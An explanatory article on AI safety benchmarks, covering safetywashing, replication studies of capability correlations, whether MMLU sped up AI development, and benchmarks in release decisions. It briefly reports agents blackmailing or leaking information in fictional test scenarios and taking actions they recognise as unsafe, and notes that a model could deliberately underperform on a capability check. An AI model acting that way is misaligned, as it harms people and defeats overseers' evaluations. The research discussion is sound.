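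WMDP safety scores get worse as general ability rises, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. This correlation is even stronger than the one between ETHICS scores and general ability. Ren and colleagues say such tests are not prone to safetywashing, and a company indeed can't improve its WMDP score by building a more capable model. But a weak model gets a good score without any safety work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point, noting that GPT-5 may score worse than GPT-2 on a safety test because GPT-2 couldn't help design a weapon at all.

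The misuse described in the warning has happened at least once. BBQ has a second part, included only for comparison, in which the question contains enough information to give the right answer. Scores on this part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

### Later tests of the idea

Researchers have borrowed the idea more often than they have repeated the measurements. *Frontier Lag* (2026), for example, similarly audits claims about AI capabilities in academic papers. The closest study to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents and measured general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA.

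Their results also depended on the metric. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, had a correlation of 76% with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 16%. F1 is also flawed because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. Such a program scores 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records, in this case 52.7%.

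The study also shows how unreliable small samples are. The correlation between MMLU and the share of safe records recognised was 85% with nine models but 16% with 20. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, seemed to trade off with seven models, where the correlation was −64%, but it was 2% with 18. Some of the figures in *Safetywashing* could change as much if recalculated with newer models, although the highest, such as ImageNet-A's, probably wouldn't.

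Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge can be associated with worse behaviour too. Across models, it correlated with completing customer-service tasks (60%), but also with blackmailing someone or leaking information in fictional scenarios (44%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs of the same pattern in several other tests, along with agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. This fits the contrast between ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right, and MACHIAVELLI, which tests what it does.

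### Whether MMLU sped up AI development

If benchmarks drive research, a benchmark for general knowledge such as MMLU should drive research on general knowledge. Companies put the score in their announcements, managers reward teams that raise it, and the teams choose training data and methods accordingly. On this view, MMLU helped make models more powerful before anyone knew how to make them safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves warned safety researchers about such side effects, which they called capabilities externalities.

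ImageNet is a precedent. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts most of the ethical objections to benchmarks but calls ImageNet inseparable from the deep learning revolution of the 2010s, when companies competed fiercely to classify dog breeds. MMLU played a similar role in the 2020s. TIME called MMLU perhaps the most popular benchmark of the day when OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3% on it.

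But popularity doesn't show how much difference a benchmark made. GPT-3 came out before MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and its developers could already see that larger models worked better. Among the 27 base models (models not trained as chat assistants) that Ren and colleagues examined, capability had a 96.5% correlation with the amount of computing used in training. Companies had strong commercial reasons to pay for that computing. Without MMLU, they would probably have competed on another exam.

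This defence creates a difficulty for people who promote safety benchmarks, because if MMLU hardly affected what companies did, a safety benchmark might not either. The best answer is that a target matters more where few people are working. Thousands of engineers were already trying to make models more capable, so one more test added little. A good test for a neglected safety problem could bring in researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. By this reasoning, MMLU did little harm, but as a research target it also did little for safety.

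MMLU's value for safety would then have to come from measurement. Governments can't prepare for abilities they don't know about, and without a common test they would have to rely on each company's description of its own models. MMLU let people outside the laboratories see progress. This is a good argument for testing models, but a weaker one for publishing the questions. An independent evaluator with a private exam could give much the same warning and give developers less to train on. But outsiders would have to trust the evaluator, whereas anyone can check a score on a public test.

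### The centre's rule

The Center for AI Safety states on its *AI Safety Research* page that it does not pursue research that improves safety "as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". MMLU came out two years before the centre was founded, so it can't have broken this rule. Humanity's Last Exam, the Remote Labor Index and *A Definition of AGI* all date from 2025 and measure general ability or useful work.

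The benchmarks comply with the wording, because a test doesn't improve a model by itself, but it is more doubtful that they comply with the purpose. The centre's own guide to benchmarks opens with the statement that metrics drive the field. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that leading models couldn't answer, which gives developers something close to a list of things to fix.

The centre's best defence is that these tests are for the public and governments. This is most convincing for the Remote Labor Index, since the share of freelance jobs that AI can do matters to people who will never train a model. It is less convincing for difficult exam questions, whose scores are harder to connect to any danger. The centre could have applied the advice Hendrycks and Mazeika gave in 2022 and estimated how much each test would help developers, but it doesn't appear to have published such an estimate.

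### Use in safety decisions

Developers have often quoted MMLU scores to show how much a model knows, which is different from using the scores to decide whether to release it. It remains unclear whether any company safety framework, system card or government evaluation from 2025 or 2026 bases a release or any other decision on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, MMLU or a close descendant.

A general test could serve as a cheap first check. In METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, a company can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risks if it meets three conditions:

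- Its general ability is below a set level, for example that of the leading models of early 2024.
- It scores well below those models and human experts on inexpensive tests of dangerous abilities.
- Its developers have not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

A model that fails the check needs more thorough evaluation. MMLU could help with the first condition even though leading models have saturated it, because a model that scores 50% is clearly far behind. The check wouldn't help much with the newest models, which would all fail it. Relying on it would also be unsafe if a model could deliberately answer badly.

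General exams don't measure what the more thorough evaluations are meant to measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying a harmful outcome and measuring how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. A score of 90% in college biology doesn't show how much the model adds, since the attacker may already be able to get the same knowledge from a textbook.

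Some companies also plan to use evidence other than benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's plan to monitor what share of the company's code its models write, as a sign that AI is automating AI research. The assessment describes this as too little to count as managing the risk, but the share of code is a more direct measure of that danger than an exam score.

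The centre reports that the US and UK safety institutes used HarmBench, the clearest official use of a test by this group. But HarmBench comes from research on attacks, not from the image benchmarks or MMLU, and it is unclear whether the results influenced Anthropic's decision to release the model.
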